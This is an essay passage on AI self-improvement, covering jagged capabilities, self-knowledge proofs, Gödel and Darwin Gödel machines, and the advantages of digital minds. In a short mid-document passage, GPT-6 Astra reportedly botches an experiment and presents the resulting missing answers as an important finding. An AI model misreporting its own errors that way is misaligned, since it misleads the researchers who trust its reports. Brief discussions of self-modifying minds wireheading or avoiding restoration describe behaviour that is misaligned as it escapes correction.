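AI models also differ from one another in what they do best. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored below Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. According to Mowshowitz, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", which seems fair.

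Many people expect the unevenness to fade, leading to a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a human employee does from home. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner is less sure. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she considers that the gaps might fill in, but also that AI might improve at the same rate across all abilities and stay just as jagged, or that its strongest abilities might pull further ahead. The table above shows the second case, where the 70-point gap never closes. In that case, the first AI that can do everything a person can will be far better than people at most of it.

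### Equal to an average adult, a top researcher or everyone

Even for a single ability, the date when AI reaches human equivalence depends on which human we compare it to. The average adult, Chalmers's standard, is a much lower bar than one of the AI's makers. The choice would hardly matter if the range of human ability were so narrow that AI would cross it very quickly. Grace calls one argument for this, that human brains are all similar, superficially plausible.

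Grace rejects that argument. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. You are building your own car, which can't yet do two miles an hour. It would be a mistake to expect it to match the fastest of them soon. The slow rocket cars are slow because something in them has broken, and repairing a fuel tank might take an afternoon, whereas designing a rocket car when you are starting from a very slow car might take more like two centuries.

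People may differ in intelligence for a similar reason. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them. The balance between the two could produce a wide range of ability, no matter how hard it is to design a better brain. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, but when AI passed the level of a dead person years ago, nobody took this as a sign that it would soon overtake living people.

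Her argument shows that we can't infer a quick crossing from the similarity of human brains, but not that the crossing will be slow. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) objects that the mutation story leaves too much unexplained, since the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks immeasurably greater than that between the average person and Einstein.

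*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) uses more direct evidence, the history of AI, to ask how long AI would take to get from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives several examples. Chess players' ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800. In Go, AI took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI took only two or three years to surpass the best champion, but it started from the level of a weaker champion.

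Most of these examples are board games, and recent progress has been much faster. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. So crossing the range of human ability now seems to take months or years rather than decades, which still leaves time for people to notice an AI that is better than most of them but worse than the best.

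A research community is a still higher and very different standard. By the measure of mathematics, AI passed it before matching an individual employee at ordinary office work. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so with Alpöge's help Claude did something there that the whole profession had not. In the same month, no model could do a single Epoch task to the standard of one employee.

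### Why human level should be special at all

Walsh calls it anthropocentric to treat human intelligence as a tipping point. He sees it as one region on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and asks whether the AI has to exceed an average person or the smartest one who ever lived. We learned from Copernicus that the universe doesn't revolve around the Earth and from Darwin that we are little different from the apes, and Walsh expects us to learn from AI that our intelligence is nothing special either. He allows that there may be a tipping point somewhere but sees no reason for it to be at our level. He doesn't doubt that machines will surpass us, and in 2016 he expected this to happen within 30 or 40 years.

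One reason the human level matters is that people are building AI, so the bootstrap argument starts at their level. If dolphins were building it, the argument would start at theirs. Walsh anticipates a version of this reply, that people are special because only they can design new intelligence. He objects that it assumes its conclusion, that people are intelligent enough to design a machine that could set off an intelligence explosion.

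Walsh's objection is a good one against anyone who infers an intelligence explosion from the fact that people build AI. But even without an explosion, it can matter whether AI reaches the level of its builders, because the number of people who can do the research then no longer limits how much of it gets done. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive" and answers this one by pointing to AI's unusual opportunities for rapid development. Yampolskiy, who answers Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, also leans towards expecting a singularity, though not with certainty.

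Walsh may still be right that the tipping point isn't at our level, because it could be lower. *AI self-improvement is possible*, a forum post, argues that every child is an example of self-improvement. Human children take longer to learn to walk than other animals do, and have the longest childhood of any species. The post rules out deeper neural circuits as the explanation, because people's reaction times are similar to those of other animals of the same size. It concludes that children's brains spend the time improving themselves, starting below adult human ability and eventually reaching it.

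This explanation is ingenious but speculative. A commenter suggests more simply that a baby with a more developed brain would be too big to be born safely. A child also grows up among adults who already have the abilities she is acquiring, while an AI at the frontier has no such teachers.

### The crossing that matters is in AI research

Chalmers's restatement of his argument in terms of a narrower ability, such as programming, also tells us which crossing to look for. Call the ability that amplifies itself $G$, and let $H$ be one that we care about, such as doing science or waging war. Let $G'(x)$ be the highest level of $G$ in any system that $x$ can create. Then $G$ amplifies itself, starting from people, if

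$$G'(\text{people}) > G(\text{people})$$

and if, from then on, a system with $\delta$ times as much $G$ can also create systems with at least $\delta$ times as much. By the same induction as before, $G$ will grow without limit unless something stops the work.

Chalmers only requires that for any level of $H$, some level of $G$ guarantees it, so $H$ can grow more slowly than $G$. For example, suppose that getting 100 times as much $H$ takes 1,000 times as much $G$. If $G$ grows by 10% per generation, this takes 73 generations, compared with 49 if the two abilities grew at the same rate. A weak connection delays the explosion in $H$ but doesn't prevent it. Chalmers regards the strength of such connections as an open question.

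For our puzzle, the natural choice of $G$ is the ability to do AI research, measured by the progress that a researcher or a machine makes with a given amount of time and computing power. This is again a single number, so an AI that goes from worse than its makers at AI research to better must either pass through equality or jump over it.

But equal results don't require equal abilities. An AI with poor judgement might match a good researcher by running fifty experiments where she would run one. So if the first step of the puzzle is about AI research, it still holds, but the second step doesn't follow from it, because the AI may get its results by means that people don't have.

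How much an AI's strengths help depends on whether they can make up for its weaknesses. In Epoch's October test, models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Hong and her colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. In the November test, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important results. Better coding can't fix an experiment that measures the wrong thing, so judgement seems to be the main limit. If it is, AI will match its makers at research fairly late, and by then it will be far ahead of them in mathematics and programming.

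This could support the parity objection. If judgement is the bottleneck, an AI with human judgement might gain little from its other advantages and be in the same position as we are. But the simplest version of the bootstrap argument requires only human judgement, because the AI only has to continue its makers' research.

An AI can do part of a researcher's job before it can replace her. Epoch dropped one simple charting task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. AI companies can also hand over their own research to AI piece by piece, so AI's share of that research is a better thing to track than the date when AI becomes as intelligent as a person.

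## Whether a mind must understand itself to build a better one

Nobody knows in much detail how a human-level mind works, and an AI that equalled its makers at AI research probably wouldn't know either. If building a better mind requires understanding your own, people and the AI might both be stuck. A popular saying implies that such understanding is logically impossible, because if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't".

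In *Modern Adage*, the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2016) traces the remark to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, the earliest printed version he could find. Pugh credited it to his father Emerson, a physicist, and dated it to about 1938. By 1980 other writers were crediting the biologist Lyall Watson.

Let $c$ be the complexity of a brain, and let $u(c)$ be the complexity of the most complex thing that such a brain can understand. The saying is true if $u(c) < c$ for every $c$. That is plausible if understanding something means holding every detail in mind at once. Nobody understands an airliner in that sense, yet engineers still build better ones by dividing up the work, writing things down and relying on general principles.

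It may also be enough to understand how a mind learns. Hall cites Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as Turing did, could program an adult mind in fifty years. Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead and then educating it, which Hall reckons would take less than 1% of the effort. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets". If so, the builders would need to understand only the mechanism, not what the mind later learned.

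### Aleksander's demand for complete self-knowledge

The engineer Igor Aleksander made a more serious version of the claim in a 2012 commentary on Chalmers's argument. As Chalmers reports it, Aleksander held that people can't design a machine more intelligent than themselves unless they know themselves completely and have a full theory of how the human mind works. According to Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to the commentaries, Aleksander also expected further gains in intelligence to improve design ability less and less. He didn't expect people to be able, in the foreseeable future, to design machines that are as good as we are at designing machines.

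Chalmers replied that some ways of making a mind don't require much theory. People could emulate a brain by brute force, then work out the theory by experimenting on the emulation. Artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, in which case people wouldn't need to understand the human mind.

Emulation gets us only to human level, so the other two methods matter more here. Machine learning now provides strong evidence for Chalmers's view. Trained neural networks are opaque, as Cegłowski complained, yet developers have repeatedly built better ones. They know a lot about how to produce a mind through training, such as which algorithms are efficient and how much data to use, but they learned this without a complete theory of their own minds or of the networks.

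### Describing oneself, predicting oneself and choosing a change

"Self-knowledge" can mean at least three things. A system might have a full description of itself, which is easy for a program. It might be able to predict what it will do, which no program can do in full. Or it might know which change would make it better, and only this kind of self-knowledge is directly useful for self-improvement.

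A full description of oneself sounds impossible. If a machine contains a description of all its parts, the description is one of those parts, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on forever. The way out is to use the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as material to copy. For example:

> Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

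Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces all of it, including the quotation marks. There is no infinite regress, because the quoted half describes the first half, and the first half explains how to produce the quotation.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938, the recursion theorem. Suppose that $f(x, y)$ is any computation that takes the text of a program $x$ and some other input $y$. Then there is a program $p$ that carries out this computation on its own text:

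$$p(y) = f(p, y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. Let $S$ be a procedure that turns any program $x$ into a new program, which takes an input $y$ and runs $x$ on the pair $(x, y)$. This is only text editing, so a computer can do it.
2. Write a program $q$ that takes a pair $(x, y)$, works out the text $S(x)$, and then computes $f(S(x), y)$.
3. Let $p = S(q)$. By the first step, $p$ runs $q$ on the pair $(q, y)$, so

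$$p(y) = q(q, y) = f(S(q), y) = f(p, y).$$

So whatever a program can do with another program's text, some program can do with its own. It can count its own lines, look for errors in them, or write an edited copy. In practice, most programs can do this more easily than the theorem suggests, by opening the file that contains their code. The saying about the brain is therefore wrong if "understand" means "have a complete description of". But a program can have its own text without understanding it. The numbers in a neural network describe it completely, yet you would learn almost nothing about how it thinks by reading them.

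Prediction is harder. Suppose that a machine takes $T$ steps to reach a decision, and that it begins by simulating its entire run, step by step, to find out what the decision will be. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, and the machine needs at least one more to act on the result. So

$$T \ge T + 1,$$

which is impossible. The simulation is part of the run, so a complete simulation would have to include itself and could never finish first.

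We can predict what some programs will do without running them. If a program counts to a billion and then prints "done", we know the ending without doing the counting. But no method works for every program. Suppose a forecaster could read any program and correctly predict whether it will print "yes" or "no". Kleene's theorem shows that someone could write a program that obtains its own text, runs the forecaster on it, and prints the other word. The forecast would be wrong, so no such forecaster can exist. Hall points out that Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction would fail in a similar way if a computer could carry it out, because someone could make the machine try to defeat its own predictions.

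Neither result settles whether a mind can find a change that would improve it. EURISKO had full access to its own code and mostly damaged it. But people often know that something works without being able to explain or predict it in detail. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody discovered how it relieves pain until 1971.

To improve itself, an AI needs some way of finding a few good changes to its code and rejecting enough of the bad ones. Running the new version on a hundred problems is a reasonable start. The AI doesn't need a method that works for every possible change, which a theorem rules out. Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no program can correctly decide, for every proposed change to a program's code, whether the new version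 will do what the old one couldn't.

### Can a maker make something greater than itself?

An older worry is that a product can't be greater than its maker. Von Neumann took it seriously in his 1949 lectures, collected in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He observed that different conclusions seem obvious depending on whether we think about factories or living things. In a factory, a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. It also seems that a machine must contain a complete description of anything it builds, plus instructions for building it, so each product should be simpler than its maker. But living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over many generations they have become much more complicated.

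He dealt with the conflict by designing, on paper, a machine that copies itself from loose parts. Machine $A$ can build any machine $X$ when given a tape with its description, which he wrote as $\phi(X)$. Machine $B$ copies tapes. Machine $C$ runs $B$ to copy the tape, runs $A$ to build what the tape describes, and attaches the copy to the result. If the tape describes $A + B + C$, the machine reproduces itself. The description is again used twice, here once to build and once to copy, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself.

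The same machine can also build something larger than itself. Put the description of $A + B + C + D$ on the tape, where $D$ is any extra machinery, and

$$(A+B+C) + \phi(A+B+C+D) \;\text{ builds }\; (A+B+C+D) + \phi(A+B+C+D).$$

The product has more parts than its maker, and it has everything it needs to reproduce.

Von Neumann proposed a complexity threshold below which machines can build only simpler machines. He guessed that a machine would need at least millions of parts to reach it, if the parts were of one or two dozen simple kinds. Above the threshold, he thought, the process could "become explosive", with each machine building others of greater potential. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later made the idea precise by defining a "generation rank" for anything that can produce other things. It proves that this rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring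 in most cases, but also that a threshold exists.

Von Neumann's example refutes the claim that a product is always simpler than its maker, but the maker had a complete description of $D$ from the start, on a tape that someone had to write. He also mentioned that part of the tape could change at random. A change to the description of $A$, $B$ or $C$ usually leaves the offspring sterile, but a change to the description of $D$ gives the offspring a different $D$, which its own offspring inherit. If some versions of $D$ are more useful than others, the useful ones can spread, and the improvement comes from the environment rather than from the maker's knowledge.

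Learning avoids this problem in much the same way. A program that trains a neural network is tiny compared with the network it produces, and contains no description of it. The rest of the information in the network comes from the data. So a maker doesn't need a complete description of its product, and the threshold for building a more intelligent machine may have little to do with the number of parts.

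Von Neumann also suspected that engineers were near the limit of what they could build without fundamental insights into a theory of information, though he warned that such statements can sound "awfully ridiculous 5 years later". The computer in his calculations had 5,000 vacuum tubes, while a modern chip has tens of billions of transistors.

### Bringsjord's argument from computability

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tried to prove from the theory of computation that a machine can't create something greater than itself. An ordinary computer can do anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do. Mathematicians can define more powerful machines that solve problems no Turing machine can. As Chalmers summarises the argument, an ordinary computer can never create one of these more powerful machines, so we can never reach superintelligence if we start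 with ordinary AI.

Chalmers's best answer is that a system's computational class doesn't determine its intelligence. If people are no more powerful than Turing machines, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class. Intelligence varies widely within that class, and nothing in Bringsjord's argument suggests that Einstein was near the top, so a superintelligence could belong to it too.

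He also thinks an ordinary computer might be able to build a more powerful machine. The theory rules this out only for a computer limited to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can imitate, a computer could send instructions to a laboratory to build a device that uses them, just as people can build aeroplanes without being able to fly themselves.

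Bringsjord also argues that people belong to the more powerful class and AI doesn't, so AI will never reach even human level. Chalmers sees little reason to think that people belong to that class. If they do, some natural process in the brain must be responsible, and engineers might be able to use the same process in a machine. In any case, nobody can use this argument to explain why a human-equivalent AI would stall, since it implies that there will never be one.

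### Improvement by proof

A cautious machine might change itself only when it could prove that the change was an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out how such a machine could operate. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment, which may be quite bad, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the cost of each operation, and whatever it knows about its environment. Its goal is to maximise the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

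$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\right],$$

where $t$ is the present, $T$ is the end of the machine's life and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$.

The search program generates possible rewrites of the machine's code, each with an attempted proof, until it proves that making one of them now would give a higher $u$ than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the search program.

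If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so a proof that it should switch now also proves that it shouldn't wait for something better. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the way the machine searches. Unlike EURISKO, the machine would never damage itself by trying out a bad idea.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, may never rewrite itself. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit can't be proved from its axioms. A real machine must also ignore every improvement it can't prove in the time and memory available, which is likely to be nearly all of them. Schmidhuber thinks the first restriction shouldn't worry us,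 because if an improvement has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, because people adopted fire, bread and aspirin without first proving that they would help.

There is a further difficulty if the new version will also act on proofs. Suppose that a machine reasons with axioms $T$ and wants to approve a successor that uses the same axioms. The successor will press a button only if it can prove from $T$ that pressing it is safe. To be sure that this is a good policy, the first machine has to prove from $T$ that if $T$ proves the button safe, then it really is safe. Write $P$ for "the button is safe" and $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". The machine needs

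$$T \vdash \Box P \to P.$$

This looks like a formality, but the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

The machine can prove that $T$ is trustworthy about the button only if it can already prove that the button is safe. If it could prove that $T$ is trustworthy about every button, it could prove that every button is safe, including the dangerous ones. So a machine with consistent axioms can't prove that an equal is trustworthy about every button.

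Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The machine can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only a still weaker one, so the axioms weaken with each generation. Alternatively, the successor can submit each proof to the old machine for checking before it acts. This could be useful because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but the old machine would have to keep checking proofs forever.

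The obstacle makes it hard to guarantee that a self-improving AI will remain safe, but it is much less of a barrier to self-improvement itself. A professor can't prove that her own reasoning is sound either, yet she trains students who surpass her.

### Improvement by trial: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The alternative is to make a change and see whether it helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. They point out that even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a programming agent a tool for running tests, may confuse the agent if the tool suits a different setup, so nobody could prove in advance that it would help.

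Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, the code around the model that turns it into an agent. The first harness is very simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
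2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming problems, then on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were sensible but not very surprising. For example, the agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

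The researchers also tested which parts of the system mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later progress harder. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line.

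The gains also carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the first harness scored 19% and the best one 59.5%. With o3-mini the increase was smaller, from 23% to 33%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, but the best agent from the Polyglot run reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench. So some of what the agents learned was useful on both tests, though some was more useful on one than on the other.

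None of this required complete self-knowledge, but the language model could read its failures and suggest a plausible remedy, which is a kind of partial understanding that natural selection lacks. The agents rewrote their harnesses but not the language model, and they couldn't change how the system chose parents or kept the archive. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a fairly narrow kind of self-improvement, in which an unchanging model gets better tools and working methods.

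A machine that improves by trial gets better only at what the trials measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a test leaves out something important, such as safety, the self-improvement loop could make the omission worse with each generation. EURISKO's self-promoting heuristic was an early example of this problem.

### The best agent is not always the best parent

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that programs better will also be better at improving itself, since improving itself is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, a similar system, they compared the score used to choose each parent with the best score that any of its descendants later achieved. Across both systems and both tests, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, so an agent's own score accounted for only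 about 7% to 19% of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

Their own system judges an agent by its whole family. It adds up all the problems that the agent and its descendants have solved, and divides by the number they have attempted:

$$\text{family score} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{successes} + \text{failures}}.$$

Suppose one agent solves 5 problems out of 10, and its descendants solve 11 out of 40. Another agent solves 4 out of 10, and its descendants solve 26 out of 40. The first agent scores higher on its own, but the second scores higher when each agent's results are combined with its descendants' (60% to 32%), so the system would usually choose the second.

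| System | Correlation with descendants' best score (SWE-bench, Polyglot) | Final score on 60 SWE-bench problems | Final score on Polyglot | Processor hours (SWE-bench, Polyglot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44, 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% | got stuck, 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29, 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231, 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78, 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517, 347 |

All three started from the same agent, which scored 40% on SWE-bench and 20.3% on Polyglot. Their final scores differ little. On 60 problems, the gap between 53.3% and 56.7% is only two more problems solved. The differences in correlation and computing time are more impressive, although part of the family score's advantage is that it uses more data, so luck affects it less.

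The weak correlations matter for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. An agent's skill at the work was a poor predictor of how good its successors would be, even though the two abilities look almost identical in this case. This doesn't refute the thesis, because all the agents in a run used the same models and differed only in their harnesses. Comparing such similar agents, with noisy scores, would give low correlations even if the thesis were true. But the result suggests that a machine needs some ability to predict which changes will lead to others, as well as to identify which change helps now.

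Aleksander's forecast about machines that design machines has fared less well. In a longer run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced an agent that Wang and colleagues compared with SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent. With the same language model and on problems not used in the run, the machine's design solved 40.1% and the human design 39.6%. This result covers only the design of harnesses, but the machine did that part of an AI researcher's job about as well as the researchers had.

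Later systems leave less of the process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while working on a problem instead of between rounds of testing.

### The cost of a trial

If machines can improve by trial and error without understanding themselves, people should be able to do so too. Evolution produced the human brain without understanding it. Similarly, a clinic can select the embryo with the highest genetic score without knowing what most of the variants do in the brain. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) applies the language of self-improving software to people, calling us "organic robots" who will modify our own source code. So a lack of self-knowledge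 doesn't give machines or people an advantage in principle.

The difference is that an AI can test changes to itself much faster than people can, and a failed test does less harm. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to make and test 80 new agents on SWE-bench. If a human generation takes 25 years, 80 generations take 2,000 years. The machine also discarded any agent that could no longer edit code. Nobody could treat children like that, so an experimenter who wants to improve human brains has to be fairly sure that a change is safe before trying it. That takes much more understanding than the machine needs.

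People can run faster trials if they leave their genes alone. A school can test a new way of teaching in a year, and thousands of schools can test different ones at once. A machine can test a new harness in a few hours, but it may have to wait months to find out whether a new way of training a large model works. Training a new model also takes a lot of computing power, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues left the language model unchanged.

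## What software can do to itself that a brain cannot

A human researcher and an AI that are exactly equal at AI research would do equally well on the same problem, given the same number of hours. If the AI can make itself smarter and the human can't, the explanation must be something other than intelligence, and the obvious candidate is that the AI is software.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) groups the benefits of being software under hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and adds a fourth group for human handicaps, such as biased reasoning. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a similar list of ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's list.

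Some of these advantages would make the AI more capable than the researcher from the start. For example, Bostrom expects digital minds to have larger working memories, while people can hold only four or five things in mind. An AI with a larger working memory wouldn't be the researcher's equal, so here it counts only as something the AI might add to itself later.

### Editing a mind, testing the edit and undoing it

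In Yudkowsky's memory example, an AI writes a better algorithm and installs it in itself. In Sotala's simplest case, the AI finds the algorithm in a paper and doesn't have to invent it. The researcher can read the same paper and run the algorithm on her computer, but she can't install it in her brain. The gains from better algorithms can be very large. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on one production-planning benchmark improved by a factor of 43 million. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

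The AI could also give itself new faculties. Seeing takes far more computation than geometry, but we find it easier because our brains have dedicated machinery for vision. Bostrom thinks a mind with similar machinery for engineering or programming would have a big advantage over minds like ours. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing, as easily as we recognise a blue object in yellow or red light.

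Most changes to a working mind probably make it worse, so it helps to be able to undo them. An AI can save a copy of itself before each change and restore it afterwards, which a brain surgeon cannot do for a patient. But the backup helps only if someone decides to restore it, and the change itself may affect that decision. Sotala discusses "wireheading", in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. An emulated person who was distressed about friends dying might give himself the delusion that they were all still alive, and then see no reason to restore the backup. Leaving the decision to an unmodified copy or another person would be safer.

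Copies also make much better experiments possible. Suppose that we want to know whether an operation raises IQ by one point. People's scores vary with a standard deviation of about 15, so for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, each group in the trial needs about

$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 15^2}{1^2} \approx 3{,}500 \text{ people}.$$

That makes 7,000 people, half of whom have the operation. If the subjects are instead copies of a single mind, whose score varies by only 3 points from one sitting to the next, the same formula gives about 140 copies per group, or 280 in total. The number is smaller because the two groups differ in nothing except the change. People can act as their own controls when they try a drug that wears off, but not when they have an operation.

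Sotala suggests that a digital mind could try changes on thousands or even millions of copies of itself, test each copy long and intensively, and delete those that had got worse or stayed the same. Some harm might still appear only after the tests had ended. If the copies are conscious, deleting them may be killing them, although Sotala mentions that an emulated person might accept being deleted as long as other copies survived.

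### Ten thousand researcher-years in one year

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while Bostrom puts a modern processor at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. A digital mind wouldn't necessarily think that much faster, since the brain does an enormous number of things at once. But Sotala points out that even a mind only 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year.

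Copying makes a bigger difference to the size of the workforce. A new human worker takes two or three decades to raise and train, and Sotala cites an American estimate that raising a child for the first 18 years costs $216,000 to $252,000. A copy of a digital mind can start work immediately and costs only the hardware needed to run it.

Suppose that a company runs 1,000 copies of our AI at ten times human speed. In one year they supply

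$$1{,}000 \times 10 = 10{,}000 \text{ researcher-years},$$

which is as much work as 250 people do in careers of 40 years each. Nobody in this example is any smarter than the original researcher.

Ten thousand researcher-years of work don't necessarily produce 10,000 years of progress, because some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, which Sotala quotes, describes this limit for computer programs. If a fraction $f$ of the work can be divided among $n$ workers, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

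$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/n}.$$

If the copies can divide up 90% of the research, then 1,000 of them are only 9.9 times as fast as one. Since each copy works ten times as fast as the researcher, together they do 99 years of the researcher's work in a year. Using 10,000 copies would add only one more year of progress, while doubling their speed would double the total. If the copies could divide up 99% of the work, the original 1,000 would make about 910 years of progress.

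This may be too pessimistic, because extra workers can take on a larger problem instead of finishing the same one sooner. It may also be too optimistic, because a thousand copies of one researcher have the same blind spots and would probably produce fewer different ideas than a thousand people with different training.

Published estimates of how many copies a company could run are much larger than 1,000. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about seven million digital workers, with a plausible range of 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate compares the amount of text GPT-5 produced in a day with the amount a person would think, read or write, and adjusts for how much text GPT-5 needs to finish a task. It applies only to tasks GPT-5 could do, which did not include most of an AI researcher's job. AI 2027's *Compute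 Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon running at more than ten times human speed.

### Shared memories and larger brains

When one person learns something, everyone else still has to learn it separately. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI synchronising their databases every hour, so that each copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Epoch AI similarly suggests that AIs deployed in millions of workplaces might pick up missing skills very quickly by pooling their experience.

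Copies with the same goal might also work together better than people do. In a large human group, each member has a reason to let the others do the work, since one person's effort makes little difference to the result. Sotala thinks copies could avoid this problem if they cared only about their common purpose. Such copies working in a laboratory would not argue over credit or leave for a competitor.

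An AI can also move to a larger computer. The skull and the body's energy supply limit how many neurons a person can have, and slow nerve signals limit how large any brain could usefully be. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, so a brain can be no more than about 60 centimetres wide if a signal has to cross it and return within a hundredth of a second. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system with the same delay could be the size of a dwarf planet.

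Companies are nowhere near that limit, but they add hardware quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to 1.7 million. More hardware can run more copies of a mind, let each copy think for longer, or train a larger successor, but it doesn't automatically make a given mind more intelligent.

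### One human generation and one round of trials

Anyone who wants to improve people by selecting or editing genes has to wait about 25 years for each generation to grow up. The wait for an AI depends on what the experimenter is changing:

| What changes | Time for one round | Rounds in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's harness, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | About 4 hours | About 52,000 |
| A small model's training program, in an overnight experiment | 1 day | About 9,100 |
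| A large model, if training takes three months | 3 months | 100 |
| A person's genes | 25 years | 1 |

According to AI Productivity, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy published a 630-line program called autoresearch that lets AI agents run machine-learning experiments overnight on a single graphics chip.

The quickest rounds of improvement change the least. A new harness doesn't change the model inside it, and a change that works in a small model may fail in a large one. But even the three-month round is 100 times as fast as a human generation. If each round improved ability by 1%, 100 rounds would multiply it by 2.7.

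### Emulating the researcher

We can separate the effects of being software from the effects of having an unusual kind of mind by imagining a brain emulation of the researcher. The emulation has her memories, habits and intelligence, but it runs on a computer. If it can make itself smarter and she can't, the difference must come from its being software, because the two minds are the same.

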